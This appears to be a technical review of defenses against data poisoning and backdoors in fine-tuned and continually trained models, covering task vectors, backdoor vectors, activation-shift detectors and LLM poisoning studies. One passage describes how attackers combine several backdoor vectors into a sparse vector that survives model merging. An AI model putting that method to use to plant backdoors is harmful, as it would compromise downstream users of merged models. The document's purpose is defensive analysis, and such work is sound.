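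In experiments on seven image datasets, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues found that the first epoch generally contributed the largest part of the total gradient length. The gradients from the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first. Similarly, Ilharco and colleagues found in 2022 that the task vector quickly approached its final direction during fine-tuning runs of 2,000 steps, and that a few hundred steps were enough to get nearly the full benefit of adding it. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) applies this by using the signs of a single gradient to estimate the direction of full fine-tuning.

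So the first gradient approximates the general direction of a task vector fairly well, but it is too rough to show a small amount of poison. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°, whereas poisoning 5% of the data turns the update by only 3° if the poisoned and clean gradients have equal length.

The theory also assumes full-batch gradient descent, whereas trainers normally use small random batches and often an optimizer such as Adam. Adam can give the poison a larger share of the update than its share of the data, because it rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Its first step moves every weight by about η, whether the gradient is large or small. If the clean examples affect only one half of the weights and the poisoned examples only the other half, both halves move equally far on that step, and the poison turns the update by 45° even if p is 5%.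 This example is idealized, since real gradients overlap and random batches add noise.

### How much clean runs differ from one another

Two clean runs on the same dataset do not produce the same task vector. The order of the examples and the random distortions applied to the images differ from run to run, and trainers set these with a random seed. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, report how similar the task vectors of CLIP models are when the models learn the same dataset and differ only in such training details. The cosine is 0.56 for CIFAR-100 and 0.54 for two other sets of a hundred classes. (The team overlaps with the one that studied single-task poisoning.)

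A cosine of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of about 57°. In the one-step account with gradients of equal length, poison would have to make up 60% of the data to turn the update that far. Two clean models whose task vectors have this cosine are 95% as far from each other as each is from the base model.

The differences are surprisingly regular, though. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned 50 CLIP models on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. In each layer, the length of the weight change and the angle between any two models' changes were almost constant. The models also lay at nearly the same distance from their average, 13.133 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Jang and colleagues deduce from this that each model's deviation from the average is perpendicular to all the others.

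A task vector therefore has a part that every run shares and a random part specific to each run. For a cosine of 0.55, the shared part has 74% of the vector's length and the random part 67% (the squares add up to 1). In the simple case above, poisoning 5% of the data would move the shared part by about 5% of the vector's length. The random part is about 13 times as large as that shift, so comparing whole vectors would miss the poison.

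However, the random variation is spread over a very large number of directions, while the poison's effect has one particular direction. A defender who knew that direction could measure only the movement along it, which would exclude most of the random variation. This is the main reason to study what the weight changes of different attacks have in common.

Repeated training helps in a more limited way. When Jang and colleagues averaged two models, the distance from the center fell from 13.1 to 9.2, and with five models it fell to 5.6. A trainer could likewise train the model on a suspicious task several times from the same starting weights and average the updates. The average would show the data's effect more clearly, but it would include both the poison's effect and the legitimate one.

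The problem is most extreme in LoRA adapters. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 adapters that differ only in their random seeds. The rows of an adapter's weight change, BA, are mixtures of the rows of A, which starts from random numbers and changes little during training. The weight changes of any two adapters were therefore at right angles, although their effects on the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93. The paper recommends comparing the adapters' activations instead, but this agreement also depends on depth, rising from 0.36 after one layer to 0.86 at the layer used for feature extraction. A trainer who controls every run could presumably avoid part of the problem by starting each adapter from the same A.

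### What a defender can measure

A task vector has millions of entries, so any practical test has to reduce it to a few numbers. Four quantities are the obvious candidates:

| Quantity | What it measures | How poison might change it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | How far the weights moved | Longer if the poisoned examples cause large errors, shorter if they pull against the clean ones | Learning rate, number of steps, optimizer, task difficulty |
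| Direction | The cosine with some reference vector | Turns toward the poison gradient | Seed, likeness between tasks, forgetting, learning rate |
| Distribution over layers | Each layer's share of the movement | More movement in the layers that detect the trigger or corruption | Kind of task, frozen or penalized layers |
| Singular values | How strongly a layer's change acts along each of its main directions | A strong extra direction for a simple trigger | Number of classes, adapter rank, number of steps |

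Length is the easiest of these to compute and the most dependent on the training recipe. *DisTaC* (2025) lists the learning rate, number of steps, optimizer and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) as factors that affect it, and compares CLIP models fine-tuned on eight tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. A single unusually long vector lowered the accuracy of merged models by up to 14%, so a difference in training settings can harm a merged model even when no one has poisoned the data. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports similar lengths for the standard CLIP tasks, which all use one fine-tuning recipe, but very unequal lengths for a more varied collection of tasks and recipes.

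A continual learner's trainer can compare task vector lengths more reliably than someone who downloads finished models from strangers. The trainer can use the same learning rate, optimizer and number of steps for every task, which removes much of the variation in length that is unrelated to poisoning. Tasks still differ in difficulty, however, and a clean but difficult task can produce a long update.

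The training recipe also influences direction. *CABS+* (2026) measures how much two task vectors overlap in the weights they change, and finds less overlap at higher learning rates. Overlap also shrinks between the fifth and tenth epochs as the models learn features specific to their tasks, though it does not rise or fall steadily over the whole of training. Changing the number of epochs could therefore make a clean task look less like earlier tasks.

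Some layers are more repeatable than others. Jang and colleagues found smaller angles between seeds in the bias terms and the final classifier than in the large weight matrices of the attention and multilayer-perceptron blocks, which contain most of a transformer's weights. Angles also varied much more when they compared individual rows of a matrix instead of whole layers. A test on small groups of weights can therefore locate a change more precisely, but it is subject to more noise.

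Singular values may be the most promising of the four for backdoors. A trigger is one pattern in the input, and the attacker typically wants one response to it. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), when a backdoor in a language model works through a set of hidden units that push the model's activations in a particular direction, the weight difference should have a large singular value, and its two singular vectors should show which units these are and which way they push. But a clean update may look concentrated too. *Model Merging* (2026) states that in ordinary fine-tuning, each layer's weight change is close to low rank, meaning a few directions account for most of it.

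The trace of a backdoor need not be the strongest direction in the weight difference either. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan show a backdoored language model in which the direction that cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method detects between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts, with false alarms on at most 1% of the others. These rates are for individual prompts sent to a finished model, not for poisoned tasks, and the method detects only behaviors that appear in the prompts used to calibrate it. Detectors for LoRA adapters instead use summary statistics of the singular values and need no prompts.

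### Backdoor vectors

Task vectors supplied by third parties can carry backdoors, as *BADTV* (2025) demonstrates. To study what such a backdoor adds to the weights, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues define the backdoor vector:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Both models start from the same base weights and learn the same task, one from data with triggers and the other from clean data. Because the base weights cancel, the backdoor vector is also the difference between the two models' task vectors. For a single gradient step from those weights, it equals −ηp (g_poison − g_clean). If the two runs use different seeds, it also includes random variation from both runs.

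The experiments use CLIP image models and two attacks, each with a trigger patch covering 1% of the image. BadNets, the classic attack, stamps a fixed pattern on training images and trains the model to assign them to the attacker's chosen class. BadMerging first optimizes the pattern against the public base model, so it exploits a weakness that exists before fine-tuning.

Adding a backdoor vector to a clean model at increasing scale made the attack success rate rise sharply while accuracy on clean images stayed stable. The attack must work at a scale of 1, because adding the full vector produces the backdoored model by definition. The results at smaller scales are more informative because they show that part of the vector installs part of the backdoor, much as part of a task vector gives a model part of a skill.

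The sparsity figures show no sign that a backdoor sits in a small number of weights, where a defender could find it. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues use Hoyer's measure of sparsity, which is 0 if all the entries of a vector have the same size and 1 if only one entry is not zero. Random numbers from a bell curve would score about 0.2. Ordinary task vectors scored between 0.319 and 0.327 on the three datasets, and backdoor vectors between 0.324 and 0.333, a gap too small to be useful as a test. The similarity may partly reflect random variation between runs, which would affect many weights whatever the backdoor did.

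The researchers also measured transfer, which is the effect of one backdoor vector on another attack. Adding a second vector made the first attack more successful, especially when the two differed only in seed or patch position. Transfer was weaker between attacks with different target classes or on different tasks. A BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging attack but not the reverse, and vectors from attacks with smaller patches strengthened attacks with larger patches more than the reverse. Transfer between seeds was weaker on a larger CLIP model.

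An attacker can exploit this similarity to counter the dilution that usually weakens a backdoor when models are merged. When Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues averaged one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was 0.2% for BadNets and 27.3% for BadMerging. They then built a "sparse backdoor vector" by adding up five backdoor vectors and keeping only the entries that had the same sign in all five. This raised the success rates to 12.2% for BadNets and 97.2% for BadMerging, with accuracy on clean images still at 89.7%.

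The sparse vectors scored between 0.52 and 0.55 on Hoyer's measure, far above the normal range. However, a defender would not see that score, because the attacker publishes a complete model that mixes the sparse vector with the ordinary changes for the task. The combined vector's greater length might be easier to notice, since the procedure adds the vectors instead of averaging them.

BadMerging's triggers kept some of their effect even when all the merged models were clean, because the base model was already vulnerable to them. Inspecting a task vector cannot reveal the part of an attack that relies on such an existing weakness.

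### What the cosine table compares

To support the idea that different backdoors have a common structure, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues report average cosines between pairs of vectors:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
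| A BadMerging and a BadNets vector | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

They point out that BadMerging vectors resemble each other more than clean task vectors for the same dataset do, and take this as a sign that optimized triggers share a general structure.

The strength of this evidence depends on which models went into each pair, which the paper does not specify. Its procedure for building a sparse vector subtracts several clean models from a single backdoored one. If the pairs in the table come from that procedure, the vectors would be similar even without a backdoor. For example, three clean models trained with different seeds form an equilateral triangle, because the results of Jang and colleagues imply that they are all equally far apart. Subtracting two of them separately from the third gives two sides that meet at 60°, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. The same happens if two backdoored models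 share one clean model.

Clean task vectors also share a model, the base, but this does not create the same illusion because the base is the starting point of both runs and contains none of the random movement that happens later. A fine-tuned model contains that movement, so every difference computed from it includes the same random part.

A cosine of 0.60 or even 0.72 is less impressive against a baseline of 0.5. A cosine of 0.72 would result if the backdoored model were about a third farther from the clean models than they are from each other. That extra distance could come from the backdoor or from the attacker's additional loss term. If each pair instead used four separate models, random variation alone would give a cosine near zero, and all the backdoor figures would show real similarity. The BadNets values below 0.5 rule out the simplest version of the shared-model explanation, in which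 all the models are equally far apart, but they do not show which pairs the table contains. The transfer results are better evidence of a common structure because they measure the vectors' effect on a model, although a shared model could inflate some of them too.

### Subtracting the vector of a known trigger

If unknown backdoors resemble known ones, a defender can make a backdoor and subtract it. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues call this injection backdoor vector subtraction. The defender trains one model on clean data and another on data with a simple trigger, such as a white square, computes the difference between their weights, and subtracts a scaled copy of it from the merged model. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data.

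They tested it against BadMerging with one backdoored and nine clean models. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent at a subtraction scale of 0.3. The strengthened attack uses a sparse vector built from five backdoor vectors.

| Vector subtracted | Plain attack, CIFAR-100 | Plain attack, ImageNet100 | Strengthened attack, CIFAR-100 | Strengthened attack, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
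| None | 27.3 | 84.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| White square | 20.7 | 66.8 | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| BadNets pattern | 16.6 | 65.3 | 89.2 | 99.9 |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a point in all these cases, so the defense is cheap at this scale.

A larger subtraction, at a scale of 0.5, reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points and lowered the plain attack's success rate to 11.1% on CIFAR-100 and 50.7% on ImageNet100.

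The benefit is uneven. At a scale of 0.3, the white square lowered the plain attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 by 6.6 points, which is less than the 12-point standard deviation of the undefended rate. The strengthened attack on ImageNet100 was almost unaffected. Results at a scale of 0.5 also varied by architecture. On the larger CLIP model, the strengthened attack's success rate fell from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet100. On ConvNeXt, an image network with a different design, it fell only from 100% to 97.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 100% to 73.0% on ImageNet100.

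These comparisons are against models with no defense. A stricter test would subtract the difference between two clean models, scaled to the same length, to show how much of the effect comes from the known trigger and how much from disturbing the weights. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues present the method as a simple baseline, not a final solution. They tested it on merged models, so its value in a task sequence is unknown. A trainer who applied it after every task would lose some accuracy each time, and the results contain no evidence that a white-square vector would undo the damage from blurred images.

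### Why a backdoor vector is not a detector

Computing a backdoor vector requires a clean version of the suspect model, trained on the same task without the poison. Defenders rarely have one. In single-task poisoning, a trainer who had clean data for the new task would train on that data instead. The subtraction defense avoids this requirement because the defender makes both models, but it works the same way on every model and doesn't detect whether a particular one is backdoored.

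A defender with clean data for the same task could train a second model and compare it with the suspect model. If the two were trained with different seeds, they could differ by almost the full length of a task vector even when neither contains a backdoor. The defender would first have to learn how large such differences normally are and which directions they take.

Some related methods replace the clean twin with something easier to obtain. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the defender fine-tunes the suspect model further on triggered examples, takes the resulting weight change as an estimate of the trigger's direction, and subtracts it from the suspect model. The defender needs triggered examples but no clean model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) deals with backdoors that become active only after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits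 to save memory. The defender can produce the model before and after quantization, and uses the difference between the two as the task vector to counteract.

Other methods use reference models. The statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, requires clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model but no poisoned examples. A continual learner has no such models for its current weights, because each task starts from different weights. It has the updates from earlier tasks, but those come from other data and may not have been verified as clean.

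## Measuring how far a task shifts the model's activations

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defense that restores the saved weights and skips a task if the task shifts the model's activations beyond a limit. They set the limit from an early task that they assume is clean, and they tested the defense against their own attacks.

Pawlak and colleagues' algorithm measures the change in a layer's mean output on the same data before and after training. This quantity is better called an activation shift than a task vector, which they define, as Ilharco and colleagues do, as a difference between weights. The algorithm never subtracts one set of weights from another, but the paper presents the method as detection with task vectors, and the abstract of the 2026 proceedings version still describes it that way.

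### From activations to an angle

After a task, the trainer has two networks, the saved one and the newly trained one. The trainer runs the task's images through both and averages each layer's activations over the images. This gives two average vectors per layer, and the activation shift of layer ℓ is the distance between them:

vₗ = ‖average activation after training − average activation before training‖

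Suppose training changes the average activations of a layer's two units from (0.6, 1.1) to (0.9, 0.7). The difference is (0.3, −0.4), and its length is 0.5.

The trainer then adds up the shifts from the first layer to the last. The running total is c₁ = v₁ after one layer, c₂ = v₁ + v₂ after two, and so on up to c_L for a network with L layers. (The published pseudocode writes the distance only once, for the whole network, but a running total requires one distance per layer.)

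If we plot the running total against the layer number, we get a rising curve. The trainer draws a straight line from its first point to its last and measures the angle β between that line and the horizontal. With neighboring layers one unit apart,

tan β = (c_L − c₁) / (L − 1) = (v₂ + v₃ + … + v_L) / (L − 1)

The trainer sets the threshold α by applying the same calculation to an early task that they assume is clean. They train the model on this task several times with different random seeds, compute an angle for each run, and combine the angles into one number, for example by taking the largest. Any later task with β greater than α counts as poisoned.

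In experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, the running total rose with depth for both clean and poisoned tasks, but faster for the poisoned ones. The method relies on this observation, for which they offer no theory.

### A test of magnitude

The detector computes the angle from only the two ends of the curve, so it does not measure how the shift develops between them. The right-hand side of the formula is the average shift of the layers after the first. For a fixed network, L − 1 is constant, and a larger tangent always means a larger angle. Therefore, β exceeds α exactly when the summed shift after the first layer exceeds the corresponding sum for the threshold.

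A four-layer network shows what this leaves out:

| Task | Shifts in layers 1 to 4 | Running total | Rise after layer 1 | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 1.2 | 21.8° |
| Task A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 1.5, 2.6 | 2.4 | 38.7° |
| Task B | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.2 | 21.8° |
| Task C | 2.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.2 | 1.2 | 21.8° |

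With the clean reference as the threshold, the detector flags only task A, whose later layers moved twice as far in total. Tasks B and C have the same angle as the reference, although most of task B's shift is in the second layer and task C's first layer moved ten times as far. In a real network, a large shift in the first layer would usually spread to later layers, so an extreme version of task C is unlikely.

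The detector is therefore a test of length, like those in the previous section, but it measures the length of the shift in activations. It discards the shift's direction and how the shift is distributed over the layers. Like any measure of length, it also depends on the training recipe and the difficulty of the task.

The distances are not adjusted for layer size either. If every unit shifts by the same amount, a layer with four times as many units contributes twice as much to the sum. Wide layers and layers with large activations can therefore dominate the result.

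Using an angle instead of the sum makes no practical difference when the threshold is the largest clean value or a percentile, because the tasks stay in the same order. It matters slightly for thresholds that subtract degrees from the maximum, because equal differences in degrees are not equal differences in shift. In the table, doubling the shift raises the angle by only 77%.

### How activation shifts relate to weight changes

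The tangent-space approximation connects the two quantities. For small changes in the weights, the change in a layer's average activation is roughly the sequential update multiplied by the layer's average sensitivity to each weight:

average activation after − average activation before ≈ S̄ₗ τ

Here τ is the sequential update, and S̄ₗ is a table of how sensitive each unit in layer ℓ is to each weight, averaged over the task's images. Weight changes that don't affect the average activations contribute nothing to the result.

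Comparing activations instead of weights removes some of the random variation between training runs. Two clean runs may produce very different weight changes that do nearly the same thing, as with the adapters whose weight changes were at right angles while their predictions agreed closely. Comparing activations also avoids the problem of new output weights in class-incremental learning, because the hidden layers exist in both networks. The extra computation is small, since it takes two passes over the images, compared with the 200 passes that Pawlak and colleagues used to train each CIFAR-10 task.

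The disadvantage of this measure is that the activation shift depends on the images as well as on the weight change. The same update can produce a large shift on one dataset and a small one on another, so a shift of 1.2 on blurred images and a shift of 1.2 on sharp images may come from dissimilar changes to the model.

Batch normalization, a standard part of networks like the one in these experiments, further weakens the connection between activation shifts and weight changes. It rescales a layer's activations using averages collected during training. After a task of blurred images, those averages come from blurred images, so the activations can shift even where the trained weights have hardly changed. The detector may therefore be partly measuring the unusual appearance of the images. Pawlak and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the weight changes.

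### What averaging removes

The detector averages the activations before computing a distance, so movements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose training moves the activations for one class by (1, 0.5) and those for another by (−1, 0.5). Each image's activations have moved by about 1.1, but the average over both classes has moved by only 0.5.

When a model learns to tell classes apart, it moves their activations away from each other. Averaging over the classes cancels much of that movement and leaves the shift they have in common, which suits detecting the uniform attack. In the bait attack, the model learns to separate the blurred classes from the sharp ones, which may push their activations in opposite directions, so averaging could hide part of the attack's effect. Pawlak and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the bait attack is harder to detect because it corrupts only half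 of the classes and so changes the task's data less overall.

Averaging is a more serious problem for backdoors, where the triggered images may be a small share of the task. Suppose that 5% of the images contain a trigger, and that training moves their activations five times as far as those of the other images, at a right angle to them. If the clean images move by 1, the average moves by

√(0.95² + (0.05 × 5)²) ≈ 0.98

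The average shift is slightly smaller than it would be with no triggered images. It would be larger than in a clean task only if the triggered images moved more than six times as far as the clean ones. The example is idealized, but it shows why a detector that catches corruption of half or all of a task may still miss backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues did not test the detector on backdoors.

### Choosing the threshold

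Pawlak and colleagues evaluated the detector on the CIFAR-100 sequence from their attack experiments. They trained a ResNet-32 network (a common 32-layer image classifier) with LwF and again poisoned the fourth task. They set the threshold on the second task, because the early clean task used for this needed ten classes, like the tasks under test. For clean test tasks, they used tasks from several random splits of the dataset.

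The trainer therefore has to trust the first two tasks. The detector cannot check the first task, and poisoning that task did the most harm on CIFAR-10. An attacker could also benefit from poisoning the second task, because a large shift on it would raise the threshold and let later poisoned tasks pass.

The amount of extra training the threshold requires depends on what the random seeds change. In the paper's algorithm, each run starts from the weights saved before the early clean task, so the trainer repeats only that task. But the appendix describes the seeds as initialization seeds. If this means they set the network's first random weights, the trainer must also repeat the first task, which has fifty classes.

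The table gives the results for four of the thresholds Pawlak and colleagues tried. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the clean angles. Recall is the share of poisoned tasks the detector flagged, and accuracy is the share of all test tasks it classified correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall, uniform attack | Recall, bait attack | Accuracy, uniform attack | Accuracy, bait attack |
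|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 2.2 | 80 | 60 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| 90th percentile | 2.2 | 85 | 70 | 93.8 | 89.2 |
| Largest clean angle minus interquartile range | 8.9 | 95 | 70 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| 75th percentile | 20.0 | 95 | 80 | 84.6 | 80.0 |

At every threshold in the table, the detector catches fewer bait attacks than uniform attacks, although bait attacks did more harm to later tasks on this dataset.

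Lowering the threshold from the 90th percentile to the largest angle minus the interquartile range raises recall for the uniform attack by ten percentage points, but it also quadruples the false alarm rate and catches no additional bait attacks. Catching 80% of bait attacks means raising false alarms on one in five clean tasks.

Pawlak and colleagues recommend the 90th percentile because it has the highest accuracy and the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They compared the thresholds on the same test tasks they used to report results, whereas a trainer has to choose a threshold without knowing which later tasks contain poison, so the figures for the 90th percentile are probably a little too high.

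The false alarm rates are encouraging in one respect. If new clean tasks varied exactly as repeated runs of the early task do, a threshold at the 90th percentile would produce about 10% false alarms, and one at the 75th percentile about 25%. The actual rates were lower, at 2.2% and 20%, so different groups of CIFAR-100 classes shifted the activations no more than one would expect from repeating a single clean task. But all of these classes come from one collection of small photographs, which makes this a favorable case.

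### The counts behind the percentages

Pawlak and colleagues say that 92% of the test tasks were clean and 8% poisoned. Their results do not fit those proportions. Take the bait attack with the largest clean angle as the threshold, where the detector classified 97.8% of clean tasks and 60% of poisoned tasks correctly. With 8% of the tasks poisoned, overall accuracy would be

0.92 × 97.8% + 0.08 × 60% ≈ 94.8%

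The reported accuracy is 86.2%. If p is the poisoned share, the equation (1 − p) × 97.8 + p × 60 = 86.2 gives p ≈ 0.31, so about 31% of the tasks must have been poisoned. The other rows give about the same share, except for the bait attack at the 75th percentile, where the share can't be calculated because accuracy is 80% on both clean and poisoned tasks.

The simplest test set that fits has 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones for each attack. These counts are a reconstruction from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper:

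| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged, of 45 | Uniform attacks flagged, of 20 | Bait attacks flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| Largest clean angle minus interquartile range | 4 | 19 | 14 |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 19 | 16 |

For example, with the largest clean angle and the bait attack, the detector classified 44 clean and 12 poisoned tasks correctly, or 56 of 65 (86.2%). The same counts reproduce all the accuracies in the earlier table and the F1 scores that Pawlak and colleagues report. A test set twice as large with the same proportions would also fit. One with 8% poisoned tasks would not, so the 8% may describe an earlier or planned test set. These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper.

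The discrepancy affects how to read the accuracy column. If 8% of the tasks were poisoned, a rule that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time, so an accuracy of 86.2% would be worse than having no detector. If 20 of the 65 tasks were poisoned, that rule would be right only 69.2% of the time, and the detector clearly improves on it. Recall and the false alarm rate are safer to quote because they do not depend on the share of poisoned tasks, whereas precision would fall if poisoned tasks were rarer.

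If the reconstruction is right, the sample is also small. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 58% to 92% when 16 out of 20 attacks are detected, and about 39% to 78% when 12 out of 20 are. One false alarm among 45 clean tasks is compatible with a true rate between 0.4% and 12%. The tasks all draw on the same hundred classes, so they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater. Using the 90th percentile instead of the largest angle detects one more uniform attack and two more bait attacks.

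### Conditions the evaluation did not cover

All the evidence for the detector comes from one dataset, one network and one continual learning method, LwF. LwF's penalty acts on the same images that the detector uses to measure the shift. A stronger penalty should therefore reduce the shift for both clean and poisoned tasks, so a threshold set at one penalty strength λ may not suit another.

Equal task sizes also help the detector, because a larger task can require larger changes. A trainer who receives ten classes one month and thirty the next would need to adjust the threshold. The trainer could use a separate clean reference for each task size, but would then have to trust more tasks.

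The results are also limited to a crude attack, Gaussian blur applied to every image in the affected classes. Pawlak and colleagues expect milder corruptions to be both harder to detect and less harmful, but they do not report how recall changes with severity. That comparison would show whether the detector begins to fail before the damage becomes negligible.

They also did not compare the detector with simpler checks. Blur affects the images directly, so a measure of average sharpness might find many of the same tasks without any training. It would miss other corruptions, but the comparison would show how much the activation shift adds. Comparing the detector with the length of the sequential update would test whether the weights alone contain the same signal.

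The clean test tasks were ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, like the task used to set the threshold. A clean task of X-rays or satellite pictures would probably shift the activations much further, so the false alarm rate of 2.2% applies only to streams whose tasks look alike.

The evaluation also treats each decision separately, while errors in a real sequence can affect later decisions. If the detector misses a blurred task, the next task starts from a network that has adapted to blur. Sharp images might then move the activations back and lead the detector to flag a clean task. Pawlak and colleagues give no results for clean tasks that follow a missed attack. Restoring the saved weights removes everything the model learned from a flagged task, but the paper does not report the final accuracy of a model trained on a whole sequence with detection and rollback.

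### A related measure in language models

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning in a different setting. They made 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, by fine-tuning each on 1,000 clean examples of 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples of one further task. The poisoned examples taught the model to include content chosen by the attacker, such as a particular name, whenever it did that task.

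The model learned from all the examples in one mixture, so this was not continual learning. The aim was also different, which was to identify the task the attacker had targeted from 141 candidates, given the finished model and its base. But the proposed clue was similar, that the activations should have moved furthest on the poisoned task.

Sun and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations for each candidate task before and after fine-tuning, then ranked the tasks by the cosine distance between the two averages (1 minus their cosine similarity). The targeted task ranked in the top three for only 25 of the 108 models. Using the output of the last attention layer instead raised this to 29. Comparing the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word) raised it to 66 on the same prompts and 73 on a larger set, so access to the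 model's internals did not help find the target in this setting.

They also tested a measure closer to the one for image classifiers: the length of the change in activations relative to the activations' size, averaged over all layers. They applied it to three pairs of models, each with one poisoned model and one clean model trained on the same task with the original responses. The targeted task ranked 15th, 18th and 54th in the poisoned models and 14th, 44th and 56th in the clean ones, so only the middle pair shows a clear difference. However, each poisoned model was trained on just ten poisoned examples among about a thousand, a far smaller share than in an attack that corrupts half or all of a task.

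Sun and colleagues got better results when they compared each model's change with the average change in clean fine-tuned models. The targeted task then ranked in the top three for all 108 models. But this baseline requires clean models trained on the targeted task, and the comparison still does not identify poisoning. In all three pairs, the attention-layer version of the measure ranked the targeted task first in both the clean and the poisoned model, because both had newly learned that task.

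Sun and colleagues instead examined what the models wrote to separate poisoned models from clean ones. Their full method uses the next-token comparison to choose three tasks, then searches the responses for phrases that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model does not use. It identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models and flagged one of 30 clean models. The phrase search cannot be applied to a corrupted image classifier, which outputs only class labels.

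## Comparing each weight update with the one before it

Hu and Duan look for poisoned tasks in the model's weights. Their detector, task-to-task verification, combines the weight updates from two successive tasks and estimates whether the tasks moved the weights toward different values. They presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, along with theorems about which attacks a trainer can withstand.

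### The attribution problem

The length of each sequential update is an obvious thing to check for signs of an attack, but the clean tasks that follow a successful attack also produce long updates. Suppose that all clean tasks have nearly the same optimum, meaning the weights that would fit the task best. A clean task should then move the model only a little, unless an earlier attack has moved the model away from that optimum and the clean task pulls it back.

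A model with a single weight shows the difficulty. Each task has an optimum, and training moves the weight halfway from its old value to that optimum. The clean tasks all have an optimum of 1, where the model has settled, and one poisoned task has an optimum of 9:

| Task | Optimum | Weight afterwards | Step | Twice the step minus the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
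| Poisoned | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Clean | 1 | 3 | −2 | −8 |
| Clean | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The step of −2 comes from a clean task that undoes half the damage. The poisoned step is still the longest, so a well-chosen limit on length would flag only that step. This fails if two poisoned tasks arrive in a row. The weights then run 1, 5, 7, 4, with steps of 4, 2 and −3. The clean step is longer than the second poisoned step, so any limit low enough to catch the second poisoned step also flags the clean one. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

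### Removing the earlier history

The last column of the table avoids part of the problem. In this model, doubling the current step and subtracting the previous one always gives the current task's optimum minus the previous task's optimum.

This is because each step covers half the distance to an optimum. Twice the current step is therefore the whole distance from the old weight to the current optimum. The old weight is one previous step short of the previous optimum, so subtracting the previous step from this distance leaves the distance from the previous optimum to the current one, which does not depend on anything earlier.

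With two poisoned tasks in a row, the column would read 8, 0, −8, 0. The combination no longer depends on how much damage the clean task has to repair, but it still flags two tasks. A difference of 8 in either direction shows that neighboring tasks differ, but not which of them is poisoned. A zero does not prove that a task is clean, since the second poisoned task scores zero by matching the first.

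### The score for many weights

In a real model, training rarely moves every weight by the same fraction. Hu and Duan study penalty methods in which the weights after task t minimize

average loss on task t + ½ (θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (θ − θₜ₋₁)

The matrix Hₜ sets how strongly the penalty resists movement in each direction. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this family of penalties for sequences of linear regression tasks. The family includes ordinary ridge regression, which resists movement equally in all directions, and EWC fits the same form.

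A second matrix, Qₜ, holds the curvature of the task's loss (its Hessian). Training moves the weights most of the way to the task's optimum where the curvature is high and the penalty is low, but hardly moves them where the penalty dominates.

If τₜ is the sequential update of task t, the detection score is

dₜ = ‖Mₜ τₜ − Nₜ τₜ₋₁‖

The matrices Mₜ and Nₜ take the place of the multipliers 2 and 1 in the example. To find them, Hu and Duan first work out how the weights from two tasks ago affect each update:

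Aₜ = (Qₜ + Hₜ)⁻¹ Qₜ (Qₜ₋₁ + Hₜ₋₁)⁻¹ Hₜ₋₁

Bₜ = (Qₜ₋₁ + Hₜ₋₁)⁻¹ Qₜ₋₁

Up to sign, Aₜ is the effect of θₜ₋₂ on the current update, and Bₜ is its effect on the previous one. The two effects cancel if MₜAₜ = NₜBₜ. Many pairs (Mₜ, Nₜ) satisfy this equation, including two zero matrices, which would discard all the information. Hu and Duan therefore choose the pair closest to the (pseudo)inverses of Aₜ and Bₜ, then multiply both matrices by I − Bₜ, where I is the identity matrix.

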